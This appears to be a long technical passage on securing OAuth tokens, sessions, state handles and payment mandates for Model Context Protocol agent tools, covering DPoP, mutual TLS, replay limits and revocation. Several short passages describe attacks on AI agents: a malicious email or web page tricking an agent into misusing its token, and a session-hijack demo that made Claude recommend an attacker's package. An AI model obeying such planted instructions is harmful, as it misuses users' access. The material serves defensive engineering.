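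OAuth already lets a client request a narrower access token when it renews. The draft adds a way to tell the client the limits of what it can request, so it doesn't have to guess or start a new login. The server can still refuse any particular request.

Anyone who steals the refresh token gets every permission on the list, including those the agent has never used. The draft therefore strongly recommends binding such refresh tokens to a key. In one of its examples, though, the server returns the same refresh token after a renewal, which MCP wouldn't allow for a public client.

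Parecki's draft also differs from the OAuth 2.1 draft on how the server handles a renewal request that names no scope. Under Parecki's draft, the server repeats the scope of the previous access token. Under OAuth 2.1, the server treats the request as asking for everything the user originally approved, so a client that leaves out the field could receive a token that can delete files. Until the drafts agree, clients should name the scope they want in every renewal request. Parecki's proposal is an individual draft that expires in January 2027, and MCP doesn't refer to it.

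## Binding a token to its holder or to a single use

Rotation detects a copied refresh token only after both the thief and the client have tried to use it. OAuth's other option for public clients is to bind the token to a private key, so that a copy is useless without the key. Binding works for access tokens too. For a payment or a deletion, a server can also accept each authorization only once.

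### DPoP step by step

The usual way to bind a token is Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), which became an internet standard, RFC 9449, in September 2023. In *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, Fett, Campbell and colleagues describe how the client first creates a key pair and keeps the private key secret. When it requests a token from the authorization server, it includes a proof, which is a short statement containing the public key and signed with the private key. The server checks the signature and issues an access token bound to that key pair. The server must also bind a public client's refresh token. A confidential client's refresh token doesn't need this because the client authenticates at every renewal.

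The access token contains a SHA-256 hash of the public key, called the thumbprint, in a field named `cnf.jkt`. If the token is opaque, the tool server gets the thumbprint through introspection. The client then signs a new proof for every request, so a call to a mail server has two headers where a bearer token needs one:

```http
POST /mail HTTP/1.1
Host: mcp.example.com
Authorization: DPoP eyJhbGciOiJFUzI1NiIs...
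DPoP: eyJ0eXAiOiJkcG9wK2p3dCIs...
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: read_message
```

The proof in the second header is itself a JSON Web Token. Its first part contains the public key, and its second part looks like this:

```json
{
  "jti": "q7Rk2vX9mB4tLw0Z",
  "htm": "POST",
  "htu": "https://mcp.example.com/mail",
  "iat": 1790000000,
  "ath": "<SHA-256 hash of the access token>"
}
```

The fields `htm` and `htu` contain the request's method and address, `iat` contains the time of signing, and `jti` contains a random identifier that the client uses only once.

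#### The server's checks

The standard lists twelve checks on a proof, which the server may make in any order:

1. The request has no more than one DPoP header.
2. The header contains a single, well-formed JSON Web Token.
3. The proof has all the required fields.
4. Its type is `dpop+jwt`.
5. It uses a public-key signature algorithm that the server accepts.
6. The signature matches the public key in the proof.
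7. The proof does not contain a private key.
8. `htm` matches the method of the request.
9. `htu` matches the address, ignoring any query string.
10. If the server has given the client a nonce (a value to include in its proofs), the proof contains it.
11. The time of signing is recent enough.
12. `ath` matches the access token, and the public key matches the thumbprint in the token.

A thief who has copied only the access token can create a new key pair and sign a proof with it. That proof passes the first eleven checks and the half of the twelfth that compares the token's hash, which the thief can compute. It fails the other half because the thief's public key doesn't match the thumbprint in the token. Changing the thumbprint would invalidate the authorization server's signature on the token.

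| What the thief tries | Where it fails |
|---|---|
| Sends the token as an ordinary bearer token | The server must refuse a bound token sent this way |
| Signs a proof with a new key | Check 12 |
| Puts the client's public key in the proof but signs with another key | Check 6 |
| Reuses a proof that the client sent to a different server | Check 9 |
| Reuses an hour-old proof from the right server | Check 11 |
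| Reuses a proof from the right server a few seconds later | None of the twelve |

Binding also helps where audience checks fail. With Keycloak's default settings, a malicious MCP server could get a client to send it a token that a legitimate server would accept. If the token were bound, the client would send it with a proof made for the malicious server's address, and the legitimate server would reject that proof. Fett and colleagues consider binding more robust than audience restriction against this kind of replay, because many deployments have found audiences too cumbersome to manage.

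Binding a token with DPoP works only if the tool server supports DPoP. An older server would probably ignore the key thumbprint and accept the token from anyone. The client should also check the `token_type` in the authorization server's reply, because `Bearer` means the access token isn't bound.

### Mutual TLS

RFC 8705 binds tokens through mutual TLS. The client presents a certificate when it opens the encrypted connection, and the tool server compares the certificate's hash with the one in the token's `cnf.x5t#S256` field, as the teaching site awesome-everything explains. A thief without the certificate's private key can't open a connection with that certificate. The client doesn't send a separate proof, so logs contain nothing a thief could replay, and the connection protects the body of each request as well as its address.

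That protection ends at whichever machine decrypts the traffic. If that is a gateway, the tool server has to trust the gateway's report of which certificate the client used. Mutual TLS is also impractical for agents that run in a web page, because browsers don't let scripts use client certificates. It works better between two servers, such as an MCP server and the API behind it, where one company can manage the certificates at both ends.

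### One address for every tool

A DPoP proof covers a request's method and address, but on an MCP server these are the same for every tool. The Model Context Protocol requires each server to have a single endpoint and each client message to be a new POST to it. In a conventional web API, a proof for `GET /files/17` can't be used to delete the file, because deletion uses a different method. In MCP, a proof for `read_message` also works for `delete_message`. The `Mcp-Name` header doesn't prevent this, because although the server must reject a header that disagrees with the body, the proof covers neither, so a thief can change both.

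Fett and colleagues left the body and most headers out of the DPoP signature to keep the protocol simple and to avoid having to put HTTP messages into a standard form for signing. They rely on TLS to protect the rest. A thief can therefore exploit this gap only where the traffic is readable, such as at a gateway that decrypts it or in a debugging trace that records every header. The thief also needs both the token and its proof, since `ath` makes a proof useless with any other token.

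How much the thief can do depends first on the acceptance window, which is how long the server accepts a proof after the client signs it. The standard recommends seconds or minutes. If the window is 60 seconds and the thief sees the headers two seconds after signing, a script that sends 50 calls a second can make 2,900 calls to any tools the token allows. If the thief finds the headers in logs a day later, the server rejects every call because the proof has expired.

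A client can ask an MCP server for notifications about changes, and the server's reply then stays open until one side closes it. The server checks the DPoP proof only when the request arrives, so a thief who opens such a stream before the proof's acceptance window closes could keep receiving notifications afterwards. The server should close the stream no later than the token's expiry.

#### Identifier tracking

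A server can store the `jti` of every proof it accepts and reject any repeat until the window closes. If the client's request arrives first, the captured proof is useless. With 1,000 calls a second and a 60-second window, the server has to store 60,000 identifiers, which takes little memory.

Sharing the list between machines is harder. The July revision lets any server instance answer any request without shared storage, and operators may have chosen it for that reason. If 20 instances each keep their own list, a captured proof can still work once at each of the other 19. Fett and colleagues acknowledge that strict tracking may not be feasible in such a setup. A malicious gateway can also hold back the client's request and use the proof first for its own call.

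#### Server nonces

A server can send the client an unpredictable nonce, which the client must include in its next proofs. A client without a current nonce gets a 401 reply with a new one and tries again, which adds a round trip. The server can avoid most of these retries by sending the next nonce with an ordinary reply.

Nonces mainly protect against proofs signed in advance. Without them, malware on the client's computer can sign proofs with future dates and send them elsewhere for later use. `ath` limits the use of these proofs to the life of the current access token, because it contains a hash of the token, which can't be computed before the token exists. The proofs therefore stay usable for at most ten minutes with ten-minute tokens, but for up to a day with 24-hour tokens. Nonces don't stop the 2,900 calls, because a client may use the same nonce many times. To stop those calls, the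 server still has to track identifiers.

#### Signed bodies

RFC 9421, the standard for HTTP message signatures, lets a client sign selected headers and a hash of the body, so a thief can't turn a captured `read_message` request into a `delete_message`. The server has to check that the signature uses the key the token is bound to, or the thief could sign a new body with a different key. Fett and colleagues also allow extra fields in a DPoP proof, which could hold a hash of the body. MCP doesn't define either method, so a client and server currently need a private agreement to use one.

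| What the server adds to the time window | What a captured token and fresh proof still allow |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Any call the token permits, repeatedly |
| Nonce | The same, until the server stops accepting the nonce |
| Shared list of identifiers | Nothing if the client's request arrived first, otherwise one call of the thief's choice |
| Signed body | Repeats of the client's own call |
| Shared list and signed body | Nothing if the client's request arrived first, otherwise the client's own call, once |

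A thief who repeats the client's own call can send money again or read the client's mail, because the server returns the mail to the thief. For most tools, a short window and a shared list are enough. Tools that move money or delete data justify the extra work of signing the body.

### When the thief can use the key

If a client stores its private key in a file next to its tokens, an infostealer will copy both, and binding won't stop the thief from using the tokens. The key should be kept in hardware, or in an operating-system store that signs on request but never releases the key. Malware on the computer can still request signatures while the client is running, but once the machine is off, an attacker elsewhere can use only proofs signed in advance. If the agent runs in a web page, malicious code may also be able to start a new login with its own key, unless the authorization server asks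 the user to approve it again.

A vendor like Drift has the same problem on a larger scale if it stores its customers' tokens with the keys they are bound to. If a separate signing service held the keys and never released them, an intruder would at least have to stay inside the vendor's systems to use the tokens. Once the vendor shut the intruder out, the copied tokens would be useless, even before anyone revoked them.

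Binding doesn't help when a malicious email tricks an agent into misusing its own token, because the agent sends a valid token with a fresh proof and every check passes. The relevant controls there are narrow permissions and human approval of risky actions.

### Where adoption stands

DPoP is used outside agent protocols. WorkOS notes that the social network Bluesky requires it for every authorized request, and that FAPI 2.0, a security profile for open banking, accepts it as one of two binding methods. WorkOS also says that the Model Context Protocol (MCP) recommends binding, but that recommendation comes from OAuth 2.1, not from MCP's own security rules.

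That may change in 2027. In August 2026 the Model Context Protocol maintainers made it a priority to finalise a DPoP specification and get it adopted. According to their roadmap, updated on 16 November, the working group responsible was still forming and the next release had moved from December to 30 March 2027. Proposals have to be final about two and a half months before a release, which means mid-January. In late November the protocol's proposal index listed no accepted or finished DPoP proposal, so inclusion in the March release looks doubtful. Working groups can start experimental extensions before they have a formal proposal, so an optional version could appear sooner.

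Some developers haven't waited for the specification:

- In November 2025, damienbod (2025), in *Implement a secure MCP server using OAuth DPoP and Duende identity provider*, showed a working .NET server that accepts only DPoP tokens.
- Frontegg publishes a replacement for the official TypeScript client's connection code that signs the proofs.
- The design notes for cxxmcp, a C++ library, include both signing and verification.

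These projects show that DPoP works over MCP's existing HTTP connection, so a company that controls the client, the tool server and the authorization server can use it now. But a client connecting to an unfamiliar server can't assume DPoP will be available.

#### Proposals beyond HTTP

DPoP's method and address fields exist only in HTTP. *Application-Agnostic Demonstration Proof of Possession (DPoP) Framework* (Nandakumar and Jennings, 2026) proposes a general version for other protocols. In its September 2025 text, hosted by the IETF (2025), the server checks that an "authorization context" fits the operation. The March 2026 version was an individual draft set to expire on 2 September.

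*JSON Web Token (JWT) Profile for OAuth 2.0 Enveloped Proof of Possession* (Ambekar, 2026) is a more ambitious draft. The client places the token inside the signed proof and sends a single object, the envelope. A context field, which can contain the target address and the name of the action, replaces DPoP's HTTP fields. Under DPoP, a public client has to keep the same key for the life of its refresh token. This draft lets the client move the refresh token to a new key by signing the new key's thumbprint with the old key and wrapping the result in an envelope signed with the new key.

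Ambekar replaces the server's nonce with one that the client calculates from its public key, the time and an optional value from the server. This saves the extra round trip. But if the server's value is missing or rarely changes, malware that can use the key can calculate future nonces and sign envelopes in advance, which DPoP's unpredictable nonces prevent.

The draft lists MCP among the non-HTTP protocols that need this design, but MCP has little need for it at present. Remote MCP servers use HTTP, where DPoP already works. Local servers don't use the OAuth flow, so they have no access token to bind. The envelope's context field could be useful for remote servers, since an action name could distinguish one tool from another. The tool's arguments would still be unsigned.

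### Should binding stay optional?

Key management is the most practical objection to making DPoP mandatory. An agent application can give its parallel workers access tokens, but each call they make must also be signed with a private key. If every worker has a copy of the key, a thief has more places to steal it from. One process could hold the key and sign for all the workers, but it would have to take part in every tool call, not just in occasional renewals. A better option for confidential clients is to request a separate access token for each worker's own key, which they can do because their refresh tokens aren't bound to a DPoP key.

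A desktop client with a single process has much less to manage. It generates its own key, without a certificate or registration. If it loses the key, the user has to log in again, which is no worse than losing a refresh token.

Ambekar points out that many proxies remove headers they don't recognise. If a proxy drops the DPoP header, a server that follows the standard must refuse the bound token because it has no proof. The agent would stop working, which is annoying but safe. Ambekar argues that a single such proxy silently removes the protection for the whole chain, but this would require a server that doesn't follow the standard. Since July, MCP has also required headers of its own, such as `Mcp-Method`, so a proxy that removes unfamiliar headers already breaks MCP. A proxy can also cause trouble if the tool server receives requests at an internal address but the client signed the public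 one. The operator can fix this by configuring the server with its public address.

Weak support among authorization servers is a better reason not to require DPoP everywhere yet. An MCP client connects to many of them, and a strict rule would cut it off from every service whose authorization server hasn't added DPoP. But an authorization server that supports DPoP lists its accepted signature algorithms in its metadata, so the client can check in advance. MCP could require clients to use DPoP wherever the metadata lists these algorithms, and let them fall back to bearer tokens elsewhere.

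As an intermediate step, an authorization server can bind a public client's refresh token and still issue ordinary bearer access tokens, so the tool servers don't have to change. In the earlier example of a refresh token stolen on a Friday evening, the thief could not have renewed access over the weekend without the key. The server should still rotate the refresh token, as MCP requires. Operators should start with this step and require bound access tokens only for tools that can do serious damage.

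### Authority for a single payment

Even a bound token usually authorizes any number of calls until it expires, but a user making a payment normally wants to authorize one transaction. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, therefore gives the agent a signed mandate that limits what it may buy and expires at a set time. The agent can then pay without the user present.

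In the eBay study *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) found that AP2 doesn't require the receiving side to record that a mandate has been used. It also doesn't strictly require a check at the moment of payment that the mandate is for the merchant being paid. A thief could copy a mandate from a debugging log and submit it again before it expires. An agent could also resubmit a mandate by accident if it retries after a slow reply.

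Their remedy is a gateway between the agent and the merchant. For each payment request, the gateway does the following:

1. It checks the mandate's signature and age.
2. It hashes the details of the request, such as the task, agent, merchant and permitted action, and compares the result with a hash in the signed mandate.
3. It looks up the mandate's random identifier and records it as used, in one indivisible operation.
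4. It forwards the request to the merchant only if every check has passed.

The researchers built the gateway in Python, placed it in front of a mock merchant, and sent it simulated agent traffic. They compared it with a verifier that checked only signatures and expiry, and with versions of the gateway that had only one of the two new checks.

| Verifier | Same mandate submitted again | Mandate used in another context | Mandate redirected |
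|---|---|---|---|
| Signature and expiry only | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |
| With context check | Accepted | Blocked | Blocked |
| With single-use check | Blocked | Accepted | Accepted |
| With both | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |

In a test of 5,000 requests, the full gateway blocked every attack and the basic verifier blocked none. This result follows almost directly from the design, because each attack breaks a rule that the basic verifier doesn't check. The test confirms that the two checks cover different attacks and that the single-use check works with many simultaneous requests. It didn't measure how often attackers replay real mandates or how many real AP2 deployments lack these checks.

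At 10,000 requests a second, the two new checks added only about 1.2 milliseconds to verification, mostly for the list of used identifiers. Verification took about 3.7 milliseconds in total, of which 2.5 were for the signature that AP2 requires anyway.

Lan and colleagues probably understate how much memory this list needs. They measured a peak of about 12 megabytes and concluded that memory use would level off as the validity window grew. But each run lasted only ten seconds, so the list could never contain more than 100,000 identifiers. At the same rate, a list with a 60-second window would grow to 600,000 identifiers and need about 72 megabytes. That is still a small amount, but the list grows with the window, and a mandate for an overnight purchase needs a window of many hours.

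Lost replies are a more serious problem in practice. The gateway marks a mandate as used before it contacts the merchant. If the merchant's system then fails, the agent's retry looks like a replay, and the gateway refuses it even though nobody has been paid. The study reports no false alarms but doesn't describe a test of this case. A safer gateway would store each payment's outcome with its identifier and return it when the same request arrives again.

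Lan and colleagues acknowledge that neither check can detect when a malicious web page has tricked an agent into obtaining a valid mandate for the wrong purchase.

MCP has no equivalent of a mandate, but the operator of a tool that moves money could build one. The user would approve a particular transfer in a separate application, which signs the tool's name, a hash of its arguments, the server's address, an expiry time and a random identifier. The tool server would check this approval alongside the access token, and record the identifier in the same database transaction as the transfer. The signing key must be kept where the agent can't use it, such as on the user's phone. Otherwise a tricked agent, or a thief who controls the agent, could approve transfers without the user.

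## Session IDs and state handles

Token controls don't protect session IDs and state handles, which servers use to find stored data. Some servers in effect accepted session IDs as credentials, and servers could make the same mistake with the state handles that replaced session IDs in July 2026.

### How sessions worked

Model Context Protocol's *Transports* (2025) describes sessions in the November 2025 revision, the last to include them. The client opened with an `initialize` request, and the two sides agreed on a protocol version and listed the features they supported. The server could put a session ID in a header of its reply, and the client then had to send that ID with every later request:

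```http
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Authorization: Bearer eyJhbGciOiJIUzI1NiIs...
MCP-Session-Id: 1868a90c...
```

With the ID, the server could find whatever it had stored for that connection, such as an open browser or a half-filled shopping cart.

The client could also send a GET request to open an event stream, which the server used to send unrequested messages, such as a notice that the list of tools had changed. If the stream broke, the client could reconnect with the number of the last message it had received, and the server could send the messages it had missed. The server could end a session at any time and then had to answer any request with the old session ID with a 404 error. A client that had finished with a session was supposed to send a DELETE request to end it, but the server could refuse. The specification set no maximum lifetime for a session.

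### How an ID became a credential

The security guidance for that revision (Model Context Protocol, 2025) stated that servers MUST NOT use sessions for authentication, MUST make session IDs unpredictable, and SHOULD bind each ID to a user. Many servers didn't bind IDs to users, which was only a recommendation.

A server might mistakenly check the token only during the handshake and then accept the session ID alone. Another might check the token on every request but never compare its owner with the person who created the session. The second mistake is easy to miss in testing because a request with no token fails correctly, and the problem appears only when someone with their own valid account sends another user's session ID.

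According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3482* (2026), the official Python SDK made this mistake, finding the session by its ID alone, "regardless of which bearer token the request carried". On the newer of the SDK's two HTTP transports, an attacker could also read the reply. The session IDs were random, so the attacker would have had to find one in a log or in network traffic.

Version 1.27.2 of the SDK records who created each session. If anyone else uses the session ID, the SDK returns the same 404 error as for an unknown ID. It identifies the creator by OAuth client ID, and also by issuer and user if the server's token-checking code supplies them. Operators should make sure that this code supplies both, because all users of a hosted agent may share one client ID, and the SDK would otherwise treat them as the same person.

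### Guessed and leaked IDs

#### Reused IDs in oatpp-mcp

The oatpp-mcp library, which adds MCP to the C++ web framework Oat++, used the memory address of each session's data as the session ID. Programs reuse memory, so the server could give a new user an ID that an earlier user knew. JFrog's *CVE-2025-6515 Prompt Hijacking Attack* (2025) explains that someone with a victim's ID could make the server send false answers to the victim's client. In a demonstration, a user asked Claude for an image-processing package, and Claude recommended one that the attacker had chosen.

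The flaw affects servers that use the library's event-stream transport and that an attacker can reach over the network. JFrog's *JFSA-2025-001494691* (2025) rates it 6.8 out of 10 but doesn't name a fixed version or offer a mitigation, so operators have to check how their copy generates IDs. The US cybersecurity agency CISA had recorded no exploitation when the flaw became public on 20 October 2025, according to GCVE's *CVE-2025-6515* (2025).

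A memory address can look like a long random number, but its length offers little protection if the server keeps reusing the same few addresses. Suppose a server has 100 active sessions and an attacker can try 1,000 IDs a second:

| How the server chooses IDs | Possible IDs | Chance that one guess works | Average time to the first success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 random bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 3 × 10⁻³⁷ | About 10²⁶ years |
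| 1,000 reused addresses | 1,000 | 1 in 10 | A hundredth of a second |

A version 4 UUID, the common random format, has 122 random bits. Guessing one is 64 times faster than guessing an ID with 128 random bits, but it would still take more than 10²⁴ years.

#### Stream takeover in the Ruby SDK

Random session IDs don't protect a session once its ID has leaked. GCVE's *GHSA-QVQR-5CV7-WH35* (2026) reports that the official Ruby SDK kept one event stream for each session and didn't check who opened it. If a second client connected with the same ID, its stream replaced the first. An attacker with a valid ID could receive the victim's tool results, while the victim's stream stopped receiving data. The flaw affects versions up to 0.9.1 and is fixed in 0.9.2.

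The advisory, published in March 2026, also compares the other official SDKs. Of the ten, only those for C# and Go bound sessions to users, and most of the rest checked only that the session ID existed. The advisory presents the Python SDK as safer than the Ruby one because it refused a second stream with a 409 error. This protected a stream that was already open, but an intruder could still send requests on the session, as the Python flaw described above shows, so an SDK that blocks duplicate streams still needs to check who owns the session.

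### Why MCP removed sessions

The main reason was scaling. If a server keeps sessions in memory, its operator has to route each client's requests to the same machine or give all the machines a shared store.

Clients also defined sessions differently. *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles* (Alexander, 2026), the proposal that removed sessions from the protocol, reports that ChatGPT started a new session for every tool call, while most desktop clients kept one from launch until the user closed the program. A shopping cart tied to the session could therefore disappear between calls in ChatGPT, or be shared by every conversation in a desktop client. The Agentic AI Foundation describes this sharing as a hazard because instructions from one conversation could influence another.

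Sessions also made tool lists hard to cache, because a server could offer different tools in each session. An application with 50 subagents and 10 servers might have to fetch 500 lists, whereas now it can fetch 10 and share them.

Removing sessions did not affect most MCP servers. In Alexander's automated survey of 1,000 open-source MCP servers, 90% did not use the session ID in their own code, 2.5% stored application data under it, and 0.5% tied login data to it. The maintainers removed sessions without a deprecation period, in the same release that introduced a twelve-month minimum for future deprecations. Alexander argued that supporting both designs during a transition would have delayed the benefits of caching.

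The July revision also removed the GET stream and the option to resume broken streams, so nobody can take over a stream by presenting a session ID. Zavodchik and two colleagues at Akamai, which sells web security, conclude in *The New MCP Specification* that this eliminates session hijacking at the protocol level but leaves developers to protect application state themselves.

Servers that don't use sessions can still fail to keep users apart. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-25536* (2026) describes a flaw in the TypeScript SDK that could send one client's response to another when a server reused software objects for several connections. The flaw occurred mostly in deployments without sessions. It affected versions 1.10.0 to 1.25.3 and was fixed in 1.26.0.

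### State handles

A shopping server can now offer a `create_basket` tool that returns a handle such as `bsk_a1b2c3`. The model includes the handle when it adds something to the basket:

```json
{
  "name": "add_item",
  "arguments": { "basket_id": "bsk_a1b2c3", "sku": "shoes" }
}
```

MCP treats the handle as ordinary text. An agent can give several subagents the same basket but a separate browser each, which a single session wouldn't allow. The handle also stays in the saved chat, so the user can return to the basket the next day.

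Handles are more exposed than session IDs were because they also appear in places such as subagent prompts and text that users copy elsewhere. Server developers should assume that other people will see them.

#### How hijacking works and how to prevent it

Suppose Alice posts a transcript containing her basket's handle on a support forum. Bob, who has his own account on the same server, calls a tool with that handle. If the server loads the basket by handle alone, Bob can read or change it, even though he is using his own valid token.

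The current security guide from Model Context Protocol says that servers MUST NOT treat possession of a handle as authentication. It recommends binding the handle to the user, which takes four steps on each call:

1. Verify the access token.
2. Get the user's identity from the token. The issuer and subject fields together identify the user, since two issuers may use the same subject. The server must ignore any user ID in the tool arguments or request metadata, because the client can write anything there.
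3. Look up the stored state under the user and the handle together.
4. Refuse the call if the state has expired.

In simplified Python, the check looks like this:

```python
claims = verify(access_token)
owner = (claims["iss"], claims["sub"])
basket = baskets.get((owner, basket_id))

if basket is None:
    raise ToolError("No such basket. Call create_basket.")
if basket.expires_at <= now():
    raise ToolError("This basket has expired. Call create_basket.")
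```

When Bob sends Alice's handle, the server looks for a basket with that handle under Bob's name and finds none. He gets the same error as he would for an invented handle, so he doesn't learn that the basket exists. Alice can still get a specific message when her basket expires. Alexander recommends such messages because they prompt the model to create a new basket, while a vague error often leads it to keep retrying. He also suggests putting the expiry rule in the tool's description, so the model can read it before creating a basket.

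The same lookup also prevents the reverse attack, in which a malicious web page tells Alice's agent to save her files in a workspace that Bob created. The call fails because Alice has no workspace with that handle.

Binding a handle does not stop someone who has stolen Alice's access token, because the server treats the thief's requests as hers. If the server has a tool that lists her baskets, the thief doesn't need to know a handle.

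#### Shared state and several clients

Looking up state by both user and handle also prevents Alice from sharing a basket with a colleague. To allow sharing, the server can store a list of permitted users with the basket and check each caller against it. Online documents often work this way, so knowing a document's address isn't enough to open it.

The operator also has to decide whether all of Alice's applications may use the same handle. Adding the client ID to the lookup would stop a less trusted application from accessing work she started in another, but it would also stop her from starting a task in one application and finishing it in another. If the server lets applications share the handle, it should still check each token's scope so that an application with read-only access can't change the basket.

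A server without login cannot check a handle against a user, so the handle is effectively a bearer token. Alexander recommends giving these handles at least 128 bits of secure randomness and a limited lifetime. Even then, they are unsuitable for private data.

#### State that the client carries

Some servers avoid storing state by sending it to the client. Under the July revision, a tool that needs more information can pause and return a `requestState` value, which the client sends back with the user's answer. Zavodchik and colleagues warn that an attacker could alter this value, and note that the specification tells developers to verify its integrity but doesn't prescribe a method. The server can sign the value together with the user's identity and an expiry time, then check the signature, identity and expiry time when the value returns. A signature doesn't prevent the client from sending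 the same value twice, so the server still has to record any step that must happen only once.

### Task handles

Some tool calls take minutes or hours. With the optional Tasks extension, the server can answer such a call immediately with a task ID, which the client later uses to collect the result. Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* defines the methods in the table. The last column shows what someone with another user's task ID could do if the server didn't check who owns the task.

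| Method | Normal use | Misuse with another user's ID |
|---|---|---|
| `tasks/get` | Check progress and collect the result | Read the result |
| `subscriptions/listen` | Receive updates without asking repeatedly | Receive the result as soon as it is ready |
| `tasks/update` | Answer a question from the server | Answer in the user's place |
| `tasks/cancel` | Ask the server to stop the task | Interrupt the user's work |

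Task IDs can leak through gateway logs because the client must put the ID in the `Mcp-Name` header when it checks, updates or cancels a task. The client should also save the ID to disk so it can resume after a crash.

#### The missing rule

The extension's ownership rules are weak. The AI security company Mindgard found in *Zero Auth != Zero Trust* (2026) that the proposal behind the extension required servers to check the client's permission on every task request, but the published text omits this rule. Mindgard told the maintainers on 30 July and published its findings on 20 August. It considers the omission an editing mistake because the project's list of conformance requirements includes the rule but marks it as untestable.

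The extension's published text says that a server MAY use task IDs as bearer tokens. For servers with login, this conflicts with the general security guide, which forbids treating a state handle, such as a workflow ID, as authentication. Mindgard's claim that nothing obliges a server to check who is asking is therefore slightly overstated, but a developer who reads only the extension won't find the guide's rule.

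The permission may be meant for servers that can't identify their callers. *Tasks Extension* (Chang and McCaffrey, 2026), the original proposal, says that in many cases a server can't bind a task to a caller, so the task ID is the only protection. It removes the method for listing tasks because such a server wouldn't know which ones to show.

OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3481* (2026) reports that in versions 1.23.0 to 1.27.1 of the Python SDK, the default code for an earlier, experimental form of tasks let any connected client list everyone's tasks, read their results and cancel them, without knowing any IDs beforehand. The flaw affected only servers that had turned the feature on, and version 1.27.2 fixed it by restricting each session to its own tasks. Servers on the July revision have no sessions, so they have to identify each task's owner from the token.

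#### Applying the four steps to tasks

The lookup for baskets works for tasks too, with a few additions:

- **Store the task under the user, not the token.** A two-hour task outlives the ten-minute token that started it, and the client will collect the result with a newer token.
- **Check every ID in a subscription.** A client can list several tasks in one request, and each may belong to a different user.
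- **Use the same error for another user's task as for one that doesn't exist.** Mindgard says that even careful developers can't avoid revealing which IDs exist, but this measure, which it also recommends, does avoid it. Limiting the rate of failed lookups makes guessing harder as well.
- **Give every task an expiry time.** The extension allows an unlimited lifetime and doesn't say what happens to a task when the user withdraws the client's permission.

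### Supporting old and new clients

Servers may have to support clients from before July 2026 for some time. Vaswani (2026), in *Migrate Sessions to Stateless Requests with MCP 2026-07-28*, describes three ways to do this with version 2 of the TypeScript SDK:

| Choice | What happens to old clients | Risk from session IDs |
|---|---|---|
| Accept both versions without sessions (`legacy: 'stateless'`) | They work unless they depend on session state | Removed |
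| Accept only the new version (`legacy: 'reject'`) | They get an error that names the supported version | Removed |
| Run the old and new code side by side | They keep their sessions | Remains in the old code |

The first option suits most servers, because few of them store anything under the session ID. A server that does store state there can often replace it with handles before upgrading. Handles are ordinary tool arguments, so old clients can use them, and the server can support both versions without sessions. Running two sets of code makes sense mainly when old clients can't change how they call the tools, or when they need the old event stream.

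If the old code stays in use, its sessions still need the ownership check. The new code doesn't protect them, because an attacker can send a request in the old format. Bright Security's *MCP Session ID as Authentication* advises ending a session when its token expires or the user logs out, and limiting every session, even an active one, to between 15 and 60 minutes. If tokens last ten minutes, the server should let a session continue after a renewal only if the new token belongs to the same user.

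Some servers also used the session ID for logs, rate limits and storing PKCE data. For logs and rate limits, they can use the user's identity from the token instead. They can store PKCE data under a random value sent in OAuth's `state` parameter, which the browser returns after login.

Gateways that start a separate local server process for each session need more work. Alexander suggests choosing the process by the authenticated user, or by a cookie or header that the gateway issues. A gateway that uses a cookie must still check that the cookie belongs to the user named in the token. Otherwise, anyone who copies the cookie can reach that user's process, as they could with a session ID.

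## Revoking access

An agent's tokens may still be valid after its job is done or after a laptop holding them goes missing. Revoking them works only if whoever notices can cancel the right credential and the revocation takes effect at the tool server in time.

### Who can cancel what

| Event | Who can act | What they can cancel |
|---|---|---|
| Task finished | Agent application | The grant it used for the task |
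| User withdraws consent | User, in the client or at the authorization server | That client's grant |
| Employee leaves | Employer, at its login system and at each authorization server | New logins, and each of the employee's grants |
| MCP server removed | Client or employer, and the server's operator | The client's tokens for the server, and the server's own tokens for outside APIs |
| Theft suspected | Authorization server, or the vendor that lost the tokens | One token, one family, one grant, or every grant of an application |

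If several jobs share a grant, cancelling it after the first job stops the others. An application that ends access after every job needs a separate grant for each, usually with its own consent page. For short jobs, it is simpler to do without a refresh token and let the access token expire.

A user can usually withdraw permission on the authorization server's account page, which cancels the grant, or with a "disconnect" button in the agent application. The button may also cancel the grant, or it may only delete the application's own copy of the tokens, so a stolen copy still works. The account page is safer when the user can't tell which the button does.

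When an employee leaves, the employer normally disables the account at its identity provider, the system that staff log in through. This doesn't necessarily end the grants the employee gave to agents. Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell (2026) explain in *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* that when one application gets access to another through OAuth, the connection isn't visible to the identity provider behind both logins. If nobody cancels the grant and it has no absolute time limit, the former employee's agent can keep renewing its tokens.

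When a single token is stolen, reuse detection can sometimes revoke its token family automatically. After a break-in at a vendor, the authorization server's operator can cancel all of the vendor's grants at once, as happened with Drift. The vendor can also cancel them itself, but the standard revocation request covers only one token, so cancelling 50,000 grants at 100 requests a second takes a little over eight minutes. Each request must include the token, so the vendor shouldn't wipe a compromised token store until it has sent all the requests.

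### The revocation endpoint

The standard request comes from Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu (2013), in *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation*, also known as RFC 7009. A desktop client that wants to give up its access sends its current refresh token to the authorization server:

```http
POST /revoke HTTP/1.1
Host: auth.example.com
Content-Type: application/x-www-form-urlencoded

token=R2&token_type_hint=refresh_token&client_id=desktop-agent
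```

A confidential client also has to authenticate. The server then checks that it issued the token to this client, and refuses the request if it didn't. Otherwise it cancels the token immediately, although the change may take a moment to reach all of its machines.

What else the server cancels depends on which token the client sent:

- **Refresh token.** Every server that implements the standard MUST be able to cancel it. If the server can also cancel access tokens, it SHOULD cancel all those from the same grant.
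- **Access token.** The server SHOULD support this, and MAY cancel the refresh token too.

A client that asks the server to revoke only its access token may leave the refresh token working. It should send the refresh token for revocation and keep its own copy until the server confirms the request.

A status 200 reply doesn't prove that the server has just cancelled a token, because the server also sends it when the token was already invalid. Suppose a client crashed after a renewal and still has `R1`, which the server has replaced with `R2`. If the client tries to revoke `R1`, it may get a 200 reply while `R2` stays valid. After a 503 reply, the client has to assume the token still exists and try again later.

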